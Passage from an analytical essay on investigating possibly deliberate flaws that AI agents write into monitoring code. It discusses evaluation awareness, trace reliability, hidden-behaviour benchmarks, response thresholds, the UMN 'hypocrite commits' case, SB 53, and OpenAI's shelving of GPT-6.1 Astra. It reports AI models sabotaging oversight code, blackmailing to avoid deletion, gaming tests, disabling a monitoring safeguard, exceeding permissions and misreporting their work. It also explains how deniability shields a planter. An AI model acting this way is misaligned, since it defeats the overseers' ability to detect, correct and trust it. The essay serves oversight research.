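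No one has yet shown how reliably such tests separate a saboteur from an honest agent. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes testing this with pairs of models that do the same bad thing for different reasons, and describes a rough attempt. In one version, the model has to pay back a friend but also has a hidden task of sending money to an address that differs from the friend's by one letter. In the other, the model only has to pay the friend, but the researchers have changed the address everywhere it appears, so it unknowingly sends the money to the wrong place. A good investigation should incriminate the first model and clear the second. The example resembles a bugdoor because in both cases the evidence looks like a typing mistake.

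### Incidents that nobody can reproduce

All these tests require recreating the original situation. According to the essay, the company must at least have kept the full message history and copies of the files as they were at the time. Even then, the agent may have used live services that have since changed. The essay suggests a language model could imitate their replies, but mistakes in the imitation might alter the agent's behaviour or make it suspicious.

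*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes several more obstacles to rerunning a session, which are worse for outsiders. A model chooses its words partly at random, so a single rerun may not repeat what happened. The documents it searches may have changed. The provider may have updated the model, or may send requests to different models without telling the customer. A customer who reruns last month's session might therefore be testing a different model from the one that wrote the flaw.

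Someone must also notice the incident. The essay reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to monitor their internal coding agents. It warns that monitoring must not produce many false alarms, because each investigation takes a lot of work. A tool like CHIVE could reduce that work for behaviour that a short prompt can reproduce, but a session with hundreds of steps and live services is much harder to investigate this way.

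### Models that suspect a test

Rerunning an incident can give the model clues that the situation is not real, and a model that suspects it is being observed may behave better than it otherwise would. Tests for misalignment are especially vulnerable to this because, as UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains, they have to establish whether a model will actually misbehave, while tests of ability measure what it can do.

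Aditya and Gerson distinguish two kinds of suspicion. In *simulation awareness*, the model detects that the setting seems artificial but doesn't identify the test's purpose. In *evaluation awareness*, it infers which property the researchers are testing and adjusts its behaviour to affect the result. They consider simulation awareness less of a problem because a model has no clear way to game a test without identifying its purpose.

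In the funding-email case, Kimi K2.5 wrote in fewer than 10% of runs that it might be in a test, and it behaved almost the same in those runs as in the others. The researchers concluded that it had not adjusted its behaviour, but still left those runs out of their analysis. The comparison is reassuring only about the suspicions Kimi wrote down. Any suspicions it didn't write down would be spread across both groups, so the comparison wouldn't reveal them.

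Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. The essay includes among its benign explanations a finding that Gemini models sometimes recognised that a test was looking for a particular bad action and took that action on purpose. The essay's investigators also found that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated badly at puzzles, and that instructions did little to stop it. It mostly stopped cheating when they had it play against a human. They would have been more worried if it had continued, because cheating a real opponent suggests that the model is doing more than treating a puzzle as a game.

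An investigator therefore can't correct for suspicion by assuming that the model is always worse, or always better, than it looks. The best available remedy is to keep the rerun as close as possible to the original incident, which is difficult to reproduce.

### What a reasoning trace can and cannot reveal

The procedure uses the trace mainly as a source of hypotheses, so some inaccuracy is acceptable. A misleading trace will suggest a wrong hypothesis, but a good experiment should then produce evidence against that hypothesis. A trace that omits the real reason is a bigger problem, because the investigator may never think of the right experiment.

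Reasoning that openly discusses a motive may have little effect on what a model does. The essay cites work by Macar and colleagues on models that blackmailed people who threatened to delete them. Sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had a negligible effect on how often the models blackmailed anyone. Those sentences may show that a model had considered self-preservation, but someone who read them as a confession would have been wrong about what drove the blackmail.

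According to the essay, Rohin Shah argued that investigators need more from a trace than monitors do. A monitor only has to predict whether an agent is doing something bad, and a trace that is hard to understand may be good enough for that. A perfect oracle that answered any yes-or-no question about the model would be ideal for monitoring, but an investigator would still have to know which questions to ask.

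In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after researchers inserted defamatory content about Anthropic into the real ones, which looked like deception. Anthropic concluded that the model had taken the content for a *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, and was ignoring it as it had been trained to do. An investigator without a readable trace might have asked the oracle whether Claude was protecting Anthropic's reputation and never thought to ask about prompt injection.

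An investigator could ask the model why it wrote the flaw, but one experiment gives little reason to trust a model's account of its motives more than a well-informed outsider's. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and, separately, each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so the researchers found no sign that either had special knowledge of its own behaviour. Earlier studies of this question disagree, and larger models may do better.

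Training a model to explain itself can even make its behavior harder to predict. Karvonen and colleagues gave explanations from a model trained this way to other models and asked them to predict how it would respond if the prompt changed. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

### Looking inside the model

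If traces become less informative, investigators may have to rely more on a model's internal activity. Several tools translate that activity into words. A *natural language autoencoder* writes a description of what is active inside the model at a chosen point in the text. An *activation oracle* is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks the activity into many features, each with a short label.

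One way to test such tools is to build models with hidden behaviours and see whether an investigator can find them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 such language models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country, and does not disclose it when asked directly. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent research, the researchers made the 56 models by training versions of Llama 3.3 70B on the 14 behaviours, using two ways to instil each one and two ways to train the model to deny it. This variety helps to show whether a tool works in general or only on one specially built model.

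Karvonen and colleagues report that tools of this kind have clearly helped investigators in such tests but did not help with behaviour that arose naturally. In their own experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and had to judge whether a proposed edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. It did no better with any of the three tools than with the transcript alone. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave similar results.

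The likely reason is that a secret trained into a model often shows up where it doesn't belong. If researchers have trained a model to conceal a particular word, that word may be active inside the model even when nothing in the conversation relates to it. A natural mistake usually comes from something already in the prompt, like the parameter names that misled Gemma. The tools could generally detect both the parameter names and the mistake, but not that the names caused it. Among the edits that changed a model's behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6%.

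This suggests that, for a flaw in monitoring code, internal tools would be most useful if a third party had trained the model to write flaws in response to a trigger, because the trigger or its purpose might show up as an idea that doesn't belong in the task. The tools would be less useful for telling a shortcut from a misunderstanding, because every relevant idea is already in the task. Nobody knows which of these cases a motive for sabotage would resemble if it arose during ordinary training.

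Supporters of these tools often recommend them for generating hypotheses rather than choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In each case, a language model given only a description of the behaviour could guess the same cause. In one case, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired prompts translated into English with answers left in Russian. Four cases is a small sample, and a cause is easier to guess once someone has identified the behaviour to explain.

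The tools in these experiments could only read a model's activity, not change it. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) edit that activity. They keep the model's response fixed and measure how a change to the prompt alters the probability of each next word. They then train a small component to edit the model's internal activity so that the model behaves as if the prompt had changed. The places where this component has the most influence suggest where in the reasoning the prompt change matters, and researchers can test this with further edits. In the monitoring example, this might show where in a long trace the agent's reasoning begins to depend on whose commands the program records, but the company would still have to work out why.

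Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment covered only behaviour that an investigator could explain by editing the prompt, without tools that examine the model's internals. Those tools would be most valuable for questions that editing the prompt can't settle, such as whether a model secretly suspected a test. Anthropic already uses them for such questions when it assesses new Claude models, but it is hard to know how much to trust the answers because nobody can check them independently.

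## How to respond when intent cannot be proved

After all these tests, a company may still not know whether its model meant to leave a hole in the monitoring code. It has to decide what to do with the model anyway, including whether to keep it in service during the investigation.

### Whether the motive should matter

The case for establishing the motive first is that it helps predict what the model will do next. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests that an investigation might show which safeguards will be enough, whether the model has goals that would lead to more extreme actions, and whether the behaviour would appear outside the setting where it occurred. A simple filter would stop a confused model but not a hostile one. If the company wrongly assumes the model was confused, the filter may make things worse, because the obvious incidents will stop and the company will think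 it has solved the problem.

The case against waiting for proof of intent is that a flaw is harmful whether or not it was deliberate. Aitel warns that strangers can use a bugdoor, and they can use an accidental bug just as well. Accidental flaws also recur. A careless agent that leaves a hole in 5% of its changes will leave about 15 in every 300, and a company that acted only on proven malice would have no reason to stop it. Such a policy would also let whoever disguised their planted flaws best keep their access longest.

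These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different responses. After one of its agents removed a monitoring safeguard in October 2026, OpenAI updated its review system to block such attempts without first settling whether its agents had a wider tendency to avoid oversight, which it was still studying, according to Business Today's *OpenAI's AI agents disabled safeguards meant to monitor them*.

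| Response | Does it need a finding of intent? | What the decision depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the flaw | No | Whether anyone could exploit it |
| Re-review the author's other work | No, though suspicion makes it more urgent | How many flaws of any kind the review is likely to find |
| Limit the author's tasks | No | How often the author leaves serious flaws, and where |
| Retrain the model | No, but it needs some idea of the cause | Whether the training addresses what produced the flaw |
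| Withdraw the model | Only if suspected malice is the sole reason | The model's general reliability, or the probability and cost of sabotage |
| Warn the public | Not for a warning about the flaw, but yes for an accusation | Whether users need to protect themselves |

Retraining is the hardest of these responses to carry out without knowing why the model wrote the flaw. Clearer examples might correct a model that misunderstood its instructions, but if a third party had trained it to write flaws when a trigger appears, examples without the trigger might not remove that behaviour. Penalising the model each time a reviewer catches a flaw could also teach a hostile model to write flaws that reviewers miss.

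A public warning can usually leave out intent. Apple could tell people to update their phones without explaining how the second "goto fail" got into its code. Accusing someone of planting a flaw can ruin an honest person, and it doesn't make users safer unless someone also fixes the flaw.

### How likely malice has to be

For responses whose only purpose is to prevent sabotage, a company can compare the cost of acting with the loss it expects to avoid. Let *p* be the probability that the flaw was deliberate, *L* the loss that would follow if it was, *r* the share of that loss the response would avert, and *c* the cost of the response. Acting is better than doing nothing if

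p × r × L > c, or equivalently p > c / (r × L)

Suppose a deliberate flaw would cause a loss of 1,000. Re-reviewing everything the model has written costs 5, withdrawing the model costs 50, and either would prevent the whole loss. Suppose also that the probability of malice is 2%, which is about right for an ordinary-looking bug in security-critical code if only one flaw in a thousand is planted.

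| Response | Cost | Worthwhile above | Expected loss averted at 2% | Net benefit at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-review | 5 | 0.5% | 20 | 15 |
| Withdrawal | 50 | 5% | 20 | −30 |

The company should therefore keep the model and re-review its work. Even if the company believes the flaw was almost certainly an honest mistake, it is worth spending 5 to remove a 2% chance of losing 1,000.

Assuming that each response averts the whole loss overstates the value of re-review, since reviewers who missed one planted flaw may miss others. At 2%, re-review is worth its cost only if it averts more than a quarter of the loss. The same assumption makes the 5% threshold for withdrawal misleading, because withdrawal at a cost of 50 is worth considering only if re-review at a cost of 5 would leave some of the danger in place. If re-review averts 60% of the loss, its total expected cost is 5 + 400*p*, which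 exceeds the 50 for withdrawal only when *p* is above 11.25%.

A re-review is also worth doing, even if the probability of malice is zero, when it is likely to uncover accidental flaws that would have cost the company 5 or more.

Deniability protects a planter by keeping the probability between the two thresholds. At 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, the investigator needs further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 to reach the 5% threshold. A secret username check with a ratio of 20 would raise the probability to 29%, and the company would withdraw the model. But if the planter had left only a slightly odd choice of variable, with a ratio of 2, the probability would rise to just under 4%. The model would stay in service, and its work would get one more review.

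This protection gets weaker as the stakes rise. If the possible loss were 10,000 instead of 1,000, withdrawal would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.5%, and even a very deniable flaw would justify it. But nobody knows the loss precisely, so someone who wants to keep the model can argue for a smaller loss as easily as for a lower probability. A company would do better to agree on both figures before it has a model to defend.

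The calculation so far leaves out the harm of wrongly blaming an honest author. Suppose withdrawing an honest model does a further 50 units of harm, because the company loses a useful tool and its staff take the next alarm less seriously. The condition becomes 1,000p > 50 + 50(1 − p), and the threshold rises from 5% to about 9.5%. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that sensational claims about AI behaviour have already made future true cases less credible, so a false accusation can protect a guilty model later. When the author is a person, the accusation also harms someone who may be innocent.

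### The "hypocrite commits"

The Linux kernel's developers faced this decision in 2021 over hundreds of changes from University of Minnesota researchers who had admitted to deceiving them. The researchers had wanted to see whether someone could slip vulnerabilities into open-source software through what they called "hypocrite commits". The news site It's FOSS describes these as changes that seem beneficial but introduce other critical problems.

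The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of senior kernel developers, investigated. *Re* (Lu, 2021), an email from one of the researchers, quotes the board's report in full. In August 2020, the researchers sent five patches (proposed changes) under two invented names, one of them "James Bond". They later said one patch was a genuine fix, sent under a false name because their computer was already set up to use it. The board found some support for this, because someone in the research group had tried to make the same fix under a real name two months earlier.

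Reviewers rejected three of the other four patches. One reviewer assumed the sender was a beginner and spent time explaining how to correct the change, though the sender knew it was bad. A maintainer accepted the fourth. The researchers had meant it to be flawed, but they misunderstood how that part of the kernel worked and wrote a valid patch. The developers later asked for the patch to be removed because the kernel does not accept anonymous contributions. They could enforce that rule without deciding whether the patch was harmful or what its author had intended.

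The group published its paper in November 2020, and other researchers soon criticised its ethics. In April 2021, the university's researchers sent more patches, which were of poor quality. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, believed they were experimenting on the maintainers again. A researcher denied it, but Kroah-Hartman asked the community to reject all patches from the university and proposed reversing those it had already accepted.

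The denial seems to have been true. According to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the April patches came from a later project and were sent in good faith, though they were unnecessary and poor. The university had an interest in saying so. Kroah-Hartman's suspicion was still reasonable after the group's earlier deception. One developer, commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), complained that these good-faith patches were bad enough to be indistinguishable from bad-faith ones.

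Developers also disagreed about what to do with the older patches. One commenter wanted to reverse everything suspicious at once, "even by association", and restore patches only when someone had cleared them. Another replied that nobody could blindly reverse 400 patches going back to 2018. The kernel developers chose to review the patches first. They kept the valid ones, removed the faulty ones and wrote correct versions where necessary.

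The board reported these results:

| Finding | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and in need of fixing | 39 |
| Incorrect, but other developers had already fixed or removed them | 25 |
| No longer relevant, because the code they changed had gone | 12 |
| Made before the research group existed, with no obvious problems | 9 |
| Incorrect, and removed at the author's request | 1 |
| Total | 435 |

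Most of the group's earlier patches were bug fixes, so reversing all of them would have brought back many of the bugs that the 349 correct ones had removed. Like withdrawal in the earlier example, blanket reversal does a lot of harm, mostly to honest work.

The review found 65 faulty commits, or 15% of those examined. That total appears to include the valid patch sent under a false name, which would leave 64. If the university is right that it sent no other deliberate flaws, the re-review's technical value came entirely from catching honest mistakes. The board aimed to identify the intent behind any flawed patches but to remove them "regardless of intent", and the second aim produced the practical benefit. It is unclear whether 15% is unusually high, because nobody re-reviewed a comparable set of patches from another source.

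The board concluded that its review process had worked as intended, since developers had caught or ignored every invalid patch in the experiment. Three patches are weak evidence, because a process that lets through 60% of flawed patches would still stop all three about 6% of the time. The same process had also accepted more than 60 honest mistakes from the same group. A commenter on LWN argued that a bad actor who didn't publish a paper about his patches would most likely never have been spotted.

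The review took a lot of work. TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* reports that Kroah-Hartman thanked the more than 80 developers who took part. A 0.5% chance of malice probably isn't enough to justify such a review, though the faults it fixed made up for part of the effort.

### What a false accusation cost

The board was careful about intent from the start. On 22 April, a day after beginning its investigation, it said the vast majority of the patches seemed to be in good faith (Corbet, 2021, *A statement on the UMN mess*). But a week later, a notice accompanying Kroah-Hartman's proposed reversals still included the statement that commits from the university's addresses "have been found to be submitted in 'bad faith'".

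In *Re*, a message to the kernel's mailing list, Machek (2021) objected that the university had not deceived anyone in 2021. The university had apologised, and Machek asked whether the kernel developers owed it an apology too.

Cook (2021), in *Re*, replied as a board member speaking for himself. He agreed that the notice should have distinguished malicious changes from valid fixes, and suggested saying that some patches had intentional flaws, others had unintentional ones, and the developers were re-reviewing everything out of caution. This wording would have justified the same review without accusing the contributors who wrote several hundred honest patches. Cook left the question of an apology to Kroah-Hartman.

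The board's recommendations did not depend on anyone's motives either. It asked the university to have an experienced developer check patches before submission, as companies with a record of poor patches had done, and promised to help write guidance for researchers. The board also said that researchers should be able to trust kernel developers not to damage their reputations over mistakes, but a commenter on LWN pointed out that none of the recommendations would achieve this. This criticism seems fair because the developers had more experience correcting patches than retracting mistaken accusations.

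### Laws that depend on harm and laws that mention deception

Legal duties to report incidents raise the same question about intent. The European Union's AI Act defines a *serious incident* by its results, such as a death, serious harm to health, or serious damage to property or the environment. An accidental flaw that leads to a death therefore counts, while a bugdoor found before anyone uses it generally does not, even if its purpose is clear.

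California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, is partly different. An analysis by the California Assembly lists four kinds of *critical safety incident* that a developer must report. Three of them depend on harm:

- Someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
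- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.

The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. No one needs to have been hurt, but the behaviour must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) adds that the behaviour must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

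A bugdoor in monitoring code fits the fourth category well, at least if the model planted it to escape oversight. An accidental hole in the same code doesn't fit, because a mistake isn't a deceptive technique, so a company that can't tell which it has can't easily tell whether it must report. The law doesn't use the word "intent", and someone could argue that "deceptive" describes only what the model did, such as giving a false account of its changes. That reading would help the company decide whether to report if the model gave such an account, but not if it wrote an ordinary-looking bug and said nothing about it.

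According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Investigating a long coding session might easily take longer than 15 days. A company that counts an incident as discovered only once it has established deception also has a reason to investigate slowly. For a large company, the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation may not outweigh that reason, though the law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

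A low probability of deception ought to be enough to justify reporting an uncertain case, because reporting should be a small burden compared with withdrawing a model. In California, reporting an incident doesn't amount to accusing a model in public, since the state's annual report on these incidents will contain only anonymised and aggregated information (Mayer Brown, 2025). The bill text reproduced by Sidley also requires large developers to summarise for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. An unresolved flaw in monitoring code could be relevant to such an assessment even if it never qualified as an incident.

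### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model because of how it behaved in tests, without claiming to know why. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor did, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on reporting its work to users.

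A standard of this kind avoids having to prove that any single act was deliberate. OpenAI could compare how often two models misreported their work over many tests, and a worse rate was reason enough to hold back the new one. A misleading report is a problem for users whether the model is lying or has lost track of its own actions. A plausible excuse for each incident would not help a saboteur, because the decision depended on the overall rate.

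The cause still matters for the repair. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the model had become better at avoiding "laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. This suggests an ordinary explanation, that training which rewarded persistence also made the model more willing to exceed its permissions. But OpenAI had yet to investigate the cause, as it planned to, so this explanation was only a possibility when it made the decision.

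According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI also intended to find the root cause, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. This could work well if the trouble came from rewarding persistence too much. But if the model had learned to misreport its work when that helped it, training on the same kinds of test might only teach it to behave better in those tests.

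OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later, in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company had also briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. That restriction helps against both a confused agent and a hostile one, so OpenAI didn't have to decide which it was dealing with. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the new Astra as the company's frontier model for customers' hardest projects.

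Shelving an unreleased model is much cheaper than withdrawing one that customers already use. OpenAI lost some weeks of sales from an improved product, but nobody had built a business on GPT-6.1 Astra, and its predecessor was still available. The decision shows that a leading developer will delay a model because of test results. It is less clear whether it would withdraw a widely used model because of one flaw that might have been deliberate.

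### "Developers won't undeploy"

Some people think investigating a model's motives is pointless because developers would keep using the model whatever the investigation found. A company racing its rivals would lose customers and time by withdrawing its best model. It could nearly always find an innocent explanation to justify keeping the model, especially if the flaw was deniable.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this objection strange, because there are many options between doing nothing and withdrawing a model. The company can act directly against the model, for example by monitoring it more strictly and accepting that it will be less useful. It can also act indirectly by giving its safety team more staff and computing power than its leaders would have approved before the incident.

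The essay then considers why a company might resist even these measures. A company that is racing will see expensive safeguards as a waste of time, but a model that sabotages research also slows the company down, so basic precautions may be in its own interest. Leaders who doubt that models can be seriously misaligned may be unconvinced by theoretical arguments but persuaded by concrete evidence.

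The first part of the reply is convincing. In the worked example, 2% was enough to justify a re-review but not withdrawal, so a finding can be useful even when it is too weak to make anyone give up the model. The appeal to self-interest applies to fewer cases than the essay suggests. A company racing its competitors has good reason to stop a model that spoils its experiments, but less reason to stop one that leaves holes in customers' software, because other people bear most of that loss.

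Evidence is least likely to persuade sceptics when the flaw is easiest to explain as an accident. According to the essay, reasonable observers would need a lot of evidence before they accepted that a model was misaligned. Leaders who doubt the danger would start from a lower prior than the investigators and could honestly reach a different conclusion from the same facts. Agreeing in advance on what would trigger each response would stop the company from raising its standard of proof after seeing which model it would have to restrict, though it wouldn't remove that disagreement.

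### Making flaws less deniable beforehand

A company can also prepare so that the next suspicious flaw leaves better evidence. The most basic step is to save the agent's transcripts and the state of its files, because nobody can rerun an incident without them. The company should keep these copies where the agent can't change them, since a separate copy of the code exposed the 2003 attempt to backdoor Linux.

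Good records also protect honest authors. If an agent shortened a routine because a test was timing out, its transcript will show the failed test. Without the transcript, the shortened routine might be as hard to explain as a deliberate flaw.

Another step is to require a specific reason for each security-relevant change when it is made. A saboteur can invent one, as the Minnesota researchers did when they presented flawed patches as improvements, but an investigator can try to verify it. If an agent writes that it removed a check because the check slowed a particular test, an investigator can restore the check and time the test. A reason like "improved performance" would be much less useful because it could fit almost any change.

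Companies can also give authors fewer choices. Suppose honest agents write their own password check in 20% of the login pages they build, and a saboteur that needs a faulty check always writes its own. Finding a home-made check then has a likelihood ratio of 5, which raises the odds of sabotage from 1:1,000 to only 1:200. If the company requires everyone to use an approved routine, and honest agents break this rule on only 0.5% of login pages, the ratio becomes 200. The same discovery now raises the odds to 1:5, a probability of about 17%, which is well above the 5% threshold for withdrawal in the earlier example.

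The rule also reduces honest mistakes, because fewer agents write their own password checks. Its main weakness is that a saboteur can move to code where no such rule applies. Passwords, encryption and monitoring are therefore sensible places to start, because a planted flaw would be most useful to a saboteur there.

Cryptographers have a similar practice for constants, the fixed numbers built into an algorithm such as a cipher. They use a *nothing-up-my-sleeve number*, which comes from a simple public recipe, so that others can see it wasn't chosen for a hidden property. The name refers to magicians showing that their sleeves are empty. For example, the widely used hash function SHA-256 takes 64 of its constants from the cube roots of the first 64 prime numbers. If the designers of Dual EC had derived its two points this way, they would have had far less opportunity to choose points with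 a secret relation. Juniper could have used such a recipe to show that its own replacement constant was innocent.

Even with a recipe for generating a constant, the designer still chooses the recipe. Cube roots of primes look natural, but so do square roots, the digits of pi and many others. Suppose one constant in 1,000 has a weakness that only the designer knows about. A designer who quietly tried 1,000 natural-looking recipes would have about a 63% chance of finding one that produces a weak constant, and could then publish it with an innocent explanation. To prevent this, the designers could finish everything else first, then publish a method for deriving the constant from a future public lottery draw.
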